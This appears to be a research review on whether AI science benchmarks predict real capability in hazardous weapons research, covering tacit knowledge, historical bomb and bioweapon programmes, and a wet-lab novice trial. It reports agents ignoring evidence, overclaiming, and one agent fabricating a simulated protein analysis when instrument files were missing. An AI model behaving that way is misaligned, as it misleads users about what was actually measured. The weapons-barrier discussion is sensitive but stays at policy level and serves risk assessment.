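Invented worlds can reveal failures like these, and some already have. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped experimenting too early in DiscoverPhysics, and GPT-5.5 passed over the right kind of curve in SciLaws-Bench.

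### When the supplied tool is wrong

A simulation can also test whether a model relies too heavily on its tools. In *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), agents measure how well a material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. An agent can design up to four heating experiments and use a simulator to fit the readings. In some tasks, the simulator leaves out something that affects the sample, such as a glued joint. The sample is a more detailed simulation, so the testers know the true values and can score the answers without a human or language model judge.

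For each property, the agent gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the truth. If l and u are the base-10 logarithms of the two ends of the range, the score is

(u − l) + 40 × the distance by which the range misses the truth

where the distance is also in logarithms and lower scores are better. A vague range costs a little, and a confident wrong one costs a lot.

In one task, the sample conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the simulator used a constant conductivity. The true conductivity at room temperature was 0.70. Claude Opus 5.5 heated the sample hard in every experiment and gave a range of 0.80 to 1.75, for a score of 2.66. GPT-6 Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating, where the simulator was nearly right, and gave a range of 0.68 to 0.72, for a score of 0.025.

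On the tasks with missing physics, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true value 99% of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 94%. Opus 5.5 scored 62% at its default setting, and the other six models scored between 20% and 56%. Advice to widen the ranges made no difference. Opus 5.5 reached 97% at a higher effort setting, but it wrote about 13 times as much text.

SciResearch-Eval uses real physical laws, so it isn't strictly an invented-world test. But a designer could just as easily supply a faulty simulator of an altered law.

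### How sound is the reasoning behind a right answer?

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents reason. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas of science. In some areas, such as molecular simulation, the agent only has to carry out well-known steps, while in others, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, it has to form and test hypotheses. The three models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

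Ríos-García and colleagues scored the results by checking the agents' answers. To score the reasoning separately, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of 626 runs. The model labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, changes of belief or commitments to an answer, and supported each label with a quotation. It then linked steps to each other, for example a test to the evidence it produced, or evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted.

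Faulty reasoning appears in the resulting diagram as missing links. A hypothesis with no link to a test is an untested claim, and evidence with no link to any later step is ignored evidence. In a check on 25 runs, human experts agreed with the model's annotations 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time.

| Share of runs in which the agent… | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
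|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| left a hypothesis untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| changed a hypothesis because of evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested a list of possible molecules and received 20, including the right one. It didn't use the list, and instead guessed at structures one by one. In another run, it calculated that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. It wrote that the molecule couldn't be the answer, but then submitted it.

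The 68% figure for ignored evidence probably overstates how poor the reasoning was. A single unused result counts against a run, so an agent that gathers more evidence is more likely to be marked as ignoring some. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its tools the most and did best on the tasks, yet it had the highest rate of ignored evidence. An agent that starts with the right hypothesis also doesn't need to revise it. And the annotations cover only what a model writes, which may leave out evidence that influenced it.

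These rates combine successful and failed runs, so they don't show how often agents reached a right answer without sound inference. In routine work, this must have happened often. The best agents solved nearly all of the guided tasks in molecular simulation and surface construction, while agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs across the routine areas. If, for example, 90% of a set of runs succeeded and 82% ignored evidence, at least 72% would have done both, because the two shares exceed 100% by 72 points. Whether those answers were unsound depends on whether the ignored evidence mattered, and in a routine procedure it often doesn't.

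Weak reasoning seems to have hurt performance more in the areas that depend on hypotheses. On the broadest versions of two chemistry tasks, even the best agent scored below 60%. In these areas, the chance that four separate attempts would all succeed was below 10%. Ríos-García and colleagues also let agents start from part of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped in a routine area, but agents interpreting spectra or identifying ions improved only when they received nearly the whole run.

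The study also offers some support for using reasoning tests to predict performance. The models answered separate questions about knowledge and reasoning in each area, and reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that the statistical model explained. But with only three models, the data can't separate reasoning from everything else that made one model better than another.

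### What a score for the final answer leaves out

A model can pass a prediction test with a wrong account of what it is studying. Weston and colleagues had each agent predict one measurement that it wasn't allowed to make. Even when the simulator lacked real physics, the measurement fell within Claude Opus 5.5's stated range every time, but the model's ranges for the material's properties missed the true values 38% of the time. Scoring only the prediction would have missed these errors. Invented-world tests that score only predictions have the same weakness, since GPT-6 Astra usually made accurate predictions under SCIGAME's altered laws without recovering the exact equation.

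Grading the explanation alone can mislead in the other direction. Opus 5.5's ranges contained the truth only 77% of the time when it correctly named the missing physics, while GPT-6 Astra's contained the truth 82% of the time when it did not name it, because it had chosen experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered. Rubrics that reward every stage of the work can give too little weight to the explanation. In SciWorkBench's catalyst task, choosing the right explanation earns only 5 of the 100 points, so an agent could choose the wrong one and still get a high score.

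A model that reasons unsoundly can still be dangerous if its answers are right. The soundness of its reasoning matters most when the user can't check the answer, as with a new threat that has no literature, because the user then can't tell a lucky answer from a reliable one. Testers can detect some of this unreliability without reading the reasoning, by repeating each task several times and scoring how often the model's stated ranges contain the true value.

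### Failures that depend on knowing the field

Other failures would not appear in an invented world, because avoiding them requires knowledge of how a real field works. A magnetic material responds differently when a magnetic field falls than when it rises, so researchers separate readings from the rise and the fall by the order in which they were taken. Some agents in SciWorkBench recognized the phenomenon but did not separate the readings properly. In an invented world, the designers would have to explain such a convention or give the model enough evidence to infer it.

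In another task, an agent had to measure the proteins in a mixture of human and microbial material, but the raw instrument files were missing. It built a simulated analysis from reference tables instead of reporting that the measurement was impossible. An invented-world test could show whether a model admits that data are missing, but not whether it knows which files a protein analysis requires.

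There is less direct evidence on whether models trust bad papers. Agents in SciWorkBench had no internet access, so they couldn't search the literature. Models in K-Bench could, but none of its ten most common failure labels covers reliance on a poor source. Brueckner and colleagues recorded how often models used a source-checking tool. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 30%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never used it. Using the tool shows some caution, but it doesn't show that a model would notice a flawed study.

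There is also little evidence on how models handle batch effects, which are differences between groups of samples that come from how they were processed, for example on different days. These differences can easily look like biological results. The closest common label in K-Bench is statistical malpractice, which graders applied to 8.4% of assessments in the life sciences and 1.1% in chemistry and materials.

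Test designers could put batch effects and misleading papers into an invented world, but the test would not show whether a model knows which real measurements tend to shift or which published methods specialists have learned to distrust.

More reading may not fill these gaps. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that papers leave out failed attempts and the small adjustments that make a published method work. A search tool can't retrieve these unpublished details. They cite a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and others trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The trials it selected did better than those that experienced chemists chose. This suggests that the missing records contain useful information and that a model can learn from them if somebody supplies them.

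### Do stronger models improve on both kinds of task?

The difference between the two kinds of failure may matter less for prediction than it seems, because stronger models might fail less often in both ways. With the same software and effort setting, Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in every field that Zhang and colleagues tested, by 8 points in biology, 12 in chemistry and materials, and 9 in physics.

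Raw files also seem to be less of an obstacle for the best models. In LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with files or links. In K-Bench, the weak models scored 1.3 to 1.5 points lower with attached files than without, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher. If both kinds of ability improve together, scores on an invented-world test could predict performance on real tasks that don't resemble the test, much as altered-law scores did across models in SciLaws-Bench.

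But some failures don't decrease steadily as models get stronger. On K-Bench, Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.16 points higher than GPT-5.6 Luna, but the graders found overclaiming in 32.6% of its assessments, compared with 9.7% of Luna's. Similarly, on LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at explaining mechanisms and designing experiments, but almost no better at producing exact outputs.

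Rankings can also differ greatly between tests. Five models appear in both SciLaws-Bench and SciWorkBench, and those that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other (rank correlation −0.6, using each model's better software setting). Effort settings could explain this. Huang and colleagues used medium effort where a model had the option, while Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 at maximum and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at medium. The software around the model also mattered. In SciWorkBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 37.6 with one agent program and 22.1 with another.

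Even within one test, two models can tie on some tasks and differ widely on others. When the simulator in SciResearch-Eval included all the relevant physics, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both did nearly perfectly, even if the first data were uninformative or the models had to pick the right simulator from a list. When the simulator left out some of that physics, Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value 32 percentage points less often than GPT-6 Astra's at default settings.

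SciResearch-Eval covers only one area of physics, so the gap may be a different size in hazardous research. Still, two models that score the same in invented worlds with reliable tools could differ widely when a tool is wrong, so equal scores are weak evidence that the models would be equally useful to someone doing hazardous research.

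## How much of weapons-relevant science depends on hands-on and unwritten knowledge?

All the tests so far end with something written, such as a formula, a list of rules or a report. In a laboratory, somebody also has to make an experiment work, and some of what that person needs to know may not be in any text. If this unwritten knowledge is a small part of the work, a model that reasons well and has read widely could supply most of what a novice needs, but if it is a large part, the tests don't measure most of what makes hazardous research hard. Sociologists of science were studying this kind of knowledge long before people worried about AI, and they still disagree with some biosecurity analysts about how much it matters.

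### Kinds of unwritten knowledge

Tacit knowledge includes both what people have not written down and what they cannot write down. The difference is central to the dispute because someone could still write down the first kind. According to Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, scientists can pass on both kinds through personal contact.

Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, use a classification that also comes from Collins. "Weak" tacit knowledge is what people could write down but don't, perhaps because everyone in the field already knows it. "Somatic" knowledge is bodily skill, which people learn by doing. "Collective" knowledge develops when specialists work together, and no single member of the team has all of it.

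| Kind | Example | Can a text convey it? | Can a test without a laboratory sample it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | A step that papers omit because every specialist does it | Yes, once someone thinks to write it down | Yes, if specialists write the questions |
| Somatic | Judging by look and feel when a mixture is ready | Partly | Hardly |
| Collective | How a team's chemists and engineers adjust to one another's work | Partly | Hardly |

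### A laser that wouldn't work from the instructions

The best-known evidence comes from a harmless piece of physics, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced this new gas laser in 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. The laser made a good case study because it was easy to tell whether the knowledge had spread to a laboratory by whether its laser worked.

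Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or staff had moved between the two. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

Collins describes one of the traps in a *Q&A* with Physics Today. The circuit diagram was correct, but it did not show that the length of the wire between the capacitor and the top electrode mattered. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire would then be too long, and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had seen a working laser would know to build a frame that held the capacitor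 close to the electrode.

The experts couldn't have written better instructions because they did not fully understand the laser. One of the scientists had four conflicting theories of how it worked. Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. But another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes it had filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

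Scientists deliberately left some knowledge out of their articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove you have done something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

In his later study, Collins followed physicists trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western laboratories took about 20 years to do it, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge and partly because some doubted the result. A team in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after exchanging week-long visits with the Russians the year before and then working beside one of them for another week. A member of the team later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present, so people who had learned the skill could take it elsewhere.

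### Copying bombs and pathogens

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons will to some extent have been "uninvented" if tacit knowledge is essential to designing them and the designers die without training successors.

The main evidence in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how long it took to copy the first bomb. In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the project top priority, but copying the bomb took four years, slightly longer than inventing it had taken. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

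These delays are weaker evidence than they appear. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort, which would have slowed the Soviet project even if its designers had known everything. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument is strongest for sophisticated weapons, which a terrorist may not need.

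The biological evidence separates knowledge from materials better. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Soviet institute in Russia developed an anthrax weapon and sent it to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant received extensive written protocols and samples, but production took five years. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the weapon's designers came to work with them. They then needed another three years of experiments to adapt the process to the plant's equipment, skills and local conditions, and the result differed from the original. This was a well-funded state programme that had expert help and did not have to hide from law enforcement.

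Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise and that secrecy makes it harder for their members to learn from one another. A model could explain each specialist's task, but that would not give a new group the experience of working together.

In another example, from civilian biology, virologists in New York State published the first synthesis of a poliovirus from commercially available materials in 2002. According to Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, the experiment depended on one ingredient that the scientists had to prepare themselves, and they had learned to judge by sight and other senses when it was ready. People without that experience failed to repeat the work, even with the written protocol and free access to materials. Vogel says that even specialists in the virus have found the skill difficult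 to acquire.

### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the most useful case for comparing biology with chemistry because it tried to make both biological and chemical weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the biological programme, using interviews with former cult leaders by a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary.

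The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried to make two biological weapons between 1990 and 1993 and released large quantities of material. These releases appear to have harmed nobody, including the members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult's chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, and its sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

Danzig attributed this to biology's greater need for practical experience. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The head of the biological programme had studied viruses at doctoral level but had little experience with bacteria. This suggests that even neighbouring fields require different tacit knowledge.

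But a lack of hands-on skill was only one of the cult's problems. Bleek thinks that it probably never obtained organisms capable of causing harm, and that it would have failed at several later stages anyway. Its leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, and they shut down work several times because they feared the police. When the cult tested one of its products on mice, the mice showed no effects, but it went ahead with its attacks. Ignoring a failed test is a reasoning error that a capable model could have pointed out. The case therefore supports the view that biology is hard, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from a lack of tacit knowledge.

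Bleek warns against generalizing from one strange organization, and says its struggles came as much from bungling as from the difficulty of the work. A more competent group might have got further with the same resources.

### Why chemistry is different

Living things behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that this unpredictability increases the need for specialized knowledge. A culture can also die, change or become contaminated between one stage and the next. A pure chemical generally behaves the same way in any laboratory that controls the conditions, so a written procedure for making one contains more of what the next person needs than one for growing an organism.

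This makes chemistry easier to test on a computer, but it doesn't make chemical weapons easy to produce. Danzig's remark applied to people with appropriate training. Aum also reportedly made small quantities of several other chemical agents and tried unsuccessfully to assassinate people with some of them. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. Yet its chemical weapons remained crude or weak, according to Peter Bergen in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026).

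Some of the difficulty in chemistry comes from scale. Doubling every dimension of a vessel increases its volume eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so a reaction that stays cool in a flask can overheat in a tank. A simulator can include effects like this because engineers have equations for heat and flow. Corroded fittings, impure supplies or a frightened worker who skips a step are much harder to simulate. Handling also accounts for more of the difficulty when the product can kill the people making it.

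Designing a harmful chemical is different from making one. Bergen describes an experiment in which scientists altered a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules, and it proposed thousands within hours. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin pointed out that nobody had shown that the molecules could be made or would be stable and effective. Drug companies use the same method and find that very few candidates are worth producing.

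### The case that the barrier is small

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a report from the research organization RAND, that safety assessments place too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier. They propose breaking technical work into "elements of success" that a language model can describe in words.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary, treats tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. Under this definition, an experienced person's tips about what to watch for would count as explicit knowledge, which a model could learn and repeat.

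Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian terrorist who built a large bomb in 2011 without scientific training. He used information from the internet, chose among alternatives and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. He also kept notes, partly to instruct others. They argue that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also talked with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Those models are now well out of date, and current ones are probably better at explaining such work.

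The bombing is good evidence that a determined person can learn difficult practical chemistry alone. But the bomber still had to acquire practical skill by trial and error, and a written account doesn't remove the need for that effort. His is also a single case, selected because he succeeded, so it doesn't show how many people tried something similar and failed. And if Danzig is right about chemistry, skill with explosives is a poor guide to skill with living organisms.

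Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to the general argument without naming the RAND paper. She accepts that scientists working side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words, but says that this is only one form of tacit knowledge. People may perform an essential action without being aware of it, so they could never include it in a set of tips. She adds that a novice can't recognize an error in a model's instructions, and that even perfect instructions don't provide the skill to carry them out or adjust them to a different laboratory.

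The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from work on the same virus. Vogel emphasizes that people failed even though they had the written protocol, while Brent and McKelvey emphasize that a model can give accurate instructions. Both could be right, since accurate instructions don't guarantee a successful experiment. A model might also supply what the protocol left out, such as what to look for, and answer questions when something went wrong. To settle the matter, researchers have to watch inexperienced people do laboratory work with a model's help, as they have in some recent trials.

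The historical case for a high barrier rests on a small number of old examples: seven British laboratories, a few bomb projects, some Soviet facilities and one cult. Knowledge spreads differently now. Collins interviewed the laser builders only eighteen months after the laser's announcement, when the published articles were sketchy. He mentions a later article with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but began by telephoning the people who wrote it. A video could now show much that drawings leave out.

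The rarity of biological attacks is also weaker evidence of their difficulty than it seems. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and almost none of the recipients want to cause mass harm. It is therefore hard to tell from the historical record whether attacks are rare because they are too difficult or because few capable people attempt them.

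### Kits, robots and remote laboratories

Tacit knowledge can also become unnecessary. Collins lists several ways a difficult experiment becomes routine. One is that somebody packages it as a "turnkey" device that works without special skill. This had already begun during his laser study, when two Canadian firms were making the laser and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

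Some biologists want to do the same for their whole field by assembling organisms from standard parts, as engineers do with machines. Mukunda and Oye, whom Jefferson and colleagues quote, described synthetic biology in 2009 as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". But standardization creates a need for new skills as well as removing the need for some old ones. Jefferson and colleagues note that aircraft also consist of standard parts, but members of the public still can't build and fly an airliner.

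In studies of student teams in an international competition to engineer living cells, the students had standard parts and guidance from professional scientists, but many of the parts did not work reliably, and the teams had to repeat failed experiments repeatedly. One student planned to do both computer modelling and laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics. These observations date from around 2009 to 2011, so they are better evidence of what kind of difficulty teams faced than of how large it is now.

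Automated laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on skill more than kits. In a "cloud laboratory", robots and staff carry out instructions that a customer sends over the internet, so the customer doesn't need manual skill. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, argues that automation and outsourcing might remove present bottlenecks. It gives this as one reason to test knowledge even if equipment and materials are the main obstacle today. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, notes that some people regard AI-run cloud laboratories as a possible future route to remote weapons production.

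Automation would also make invented-world tests more realistic. A model that controls an automated laboratory sends requests and receives readings, just as it does in a simulator. As robots take over more of the physical work, these tests omit less of the job. But someone still has to notice that a robot's pipette is dripping, and robots don't supply the judgement that experienced staff use when a living culture looks wrong. The owners of a remote laboratory can also refuse suspicious orders, so a person who uses one needs less hands-on skill but has to avoid detection.

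Recent work provides clearer evidence about software than about hands-on laboratory work. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents on specialized biological programs and found that the agents could manage the first steps of using them. That could reduce the need for computing expertise, but using these programs doesn't involve physical work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes biological workflows as increasingly automated, but that doesn't show that an untrained person could run one from start to finish. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people, but the scientists had a specialized laboratory in which to make them.

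Terrorists may even learn to use AI through personal contact. CTC Sentinel describes interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that Islamic State members had come to train them in person.

### What secrecy removes

Governments keep much of their knowledge of weapons secret, and scientists withhold some findings for safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face is confidential, and that testing is often prohibited because the weapons are dangerous.

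This secret literature is written down, so it isn't tacit, but it creates a similar gap in the tests. People who write public exams can't ask about findings they have never seen, and a model that hasn't read those findings can't recall them. Invented worlds don't cover them either, because their designers don't know which obstacles the secret work revealed and so can't build in the same ones. Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concern that tacit knowledge and the uncertainty of biological data make rigorous testing hard even without secrecy.

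Most terrorists can't read the secret literature on weapons, so they would have to rediscover part of it. Invented-world tests are relevant to that task, but a high score would not show that a model could rediscover a particular result, because doing so might depend on equipment, materials or years of failed trials.

### The size of the untested share

There is no agreed way to put a percentage on unwritten knowledge, but a simple calculation shows why its size matters. If h is the share of a project's time that goes on hands-on work, and a model makes everything else s times as fast, then the new duration, as a share of the old one, is

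h + (1 − h)/s

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks and the model makes the analysis and planning ten times as fast. If hands-on work takes 80 of the weeks, the project still takes 82. If hands-on work takes only 20, the project takes 28. The same model, with the same test score, saves 18 weeks in the first case and 72 in the second.

Reasoning and hands-on work are hard to separate in real projects. A model that correctly diagnoses a failure can save weeks of hands-on work by preventing the next one. But a person who lacks an essential skill may never finish, however quickly the model does its part.

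Vogel's and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence implies that h is large in biology. The plant in Kazakhstan started with the protocols and samples, so almost everything a written test could have covered was already done, but five years of work remained. In their view, tests without a laboratory miss most of what makes biological weapons difficult. Such tests miss less in chemistry, where trained people can rely more on written procedures, but still omit much of the scale-up and handling.

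In Brent and McKelvey's view, a model can put most of the necessary guidance into words, so written tests could cover all but a small share of the relevant knowledge. But an invented-world test would miss much of what they consider dangerous, such as practical tips, suppliers and established procedures. A model recalls these from real science, which an invented world excludes by design. A good troubleshooting exam would sample them better.

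Under both views, the skill that invented worlds could still measure is working out what to do when an experiment fails. This skill mattered as much in the Norwegian bomber's success as in the Soviet plant's delays, but current invented worlds seldom include the hidden physical failures that would test it.

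## Does skill shown on a computer carry over to the laboratory bench?

Only a few studies have tested how inexperienced people do laboratory work with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, a randomized trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The models helped much less than their scores on computer-based biology tests had led most experts to expect.

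### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models, then 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

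The five tasks simulated the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used only a harmless virus. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure an amount of RNA. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

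The main outcome was completing the "core sequence" of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Each ratio in this table is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
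| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of AI users and 62.5% of the others succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference.

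Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group completed each step, except for the final step of assembling DNA. Depending on the task, their statistical model gave a probability of 81 to 96% that AI had helped people get further.

Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues fitted one model to all five tasks to get a single estimate, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with slight harm or with more than twice the success rate. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

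### Why the main result says so little

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without AI and four with it. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

The trial was too small for success rates this low. Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a doubling of the success rate.

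Most of the planning error came from two tasks. Active Site assumed in its simulations that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, several times the actual rates. These errors compounded because a participant had to complete all three core tasks.

Outside forecasters made similar mistakes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast for the core sequence was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

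The forecasters made two separate errors. The virologists' forecast for the internet group was more than four times too high, an error unrelated to AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Nearly all the forecasters also expected AI to help a lot, which was reasonable given the benchmarks of the time. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a trial co-author's post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

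The results changed forecasters' views only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the study in which 25% of AI users and 5% of the others succeeded, the estimate rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that novices' bench skill affects the risk, but that it is only one of several factors.

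### Did people who reasoned better do better?

The trial also provides rare evidence on whether abstract reasoning predicts success in a laboratory. At the end, 127 participants took the Raven's 2 Digital Short Form, a nonverbal test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern of shapes. As in an invented world, they have to infer a rule that is new to them from the evidence.

Hong and colleagues compared these scores with success at growing cells, because the later tasks had too few successes to analyse. They report the link as an odds ratio. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds increase.

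In the internet group, each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.44). For someone with a 55% chance of success, this would raise the chance to about 71%. In the AI group, the odds ratio was 1.84 (0.94 to 3.62), which is not statistically significant because the interval includes 1. But the two estimates are nearly the same, and the combined odds ratio for both groups was 1.91 (1.24 to 2.94).

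Access to AI had an odds ratio of about 1.79 on the same task, so a one-standard-deviation difference in reasoning ability was associated with about as large a difference in success as access to AI. The comparison is rough because AI access was randomly assigned, while people who score well on a reasoning test may also be more careful or persistent.

An odds ratio can be converted into an approximate correlation with an underlying skill, if that skill varies in the way the statistical model assumes:

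r = b / √(b² + π²/3), where b = ln(odds ratio)

An odds ratio of 1.91 gives a b of 0.65 and an r of about 0.34, with an interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.51. The link is real but moderate, and probably weaker than the 0.5 or so that Vaccaro and colleagues would require of a safe stand-in task. The participants were unusually able, scoring about 115 on average compared with 100 for the general population. Their scores also varied less than usual, which tends to lower a correlation.

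Hong and colleagues planned this analysis before they knew who had been in which group, but they call it exploratory. They examined six characteristics, so one might appear to matter by chance. The combined result for reasoning (P = 0.003) would still pass a standard correction for six comparisons, while the result for the internet group alone (P = 0.020) would not. Another weakness is that 26 people, many of whom had probably left early, didn't take the test.

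Previous experience in biology did not predict success, with a combined odds ratio of 1.02 (0.72 to 1.43), but the trial excluded anyone who had much of it. The result therefore applies only to small differences in experience among people who lacked practical skill. Reasoning ability did predict success in this group.

People who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at another. Of the 64 people in the internet group who attended nearly every session, 14 assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. Five did both, compared with about two expected if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with the idea that some general ability or persistence may help throughout laboratory work.

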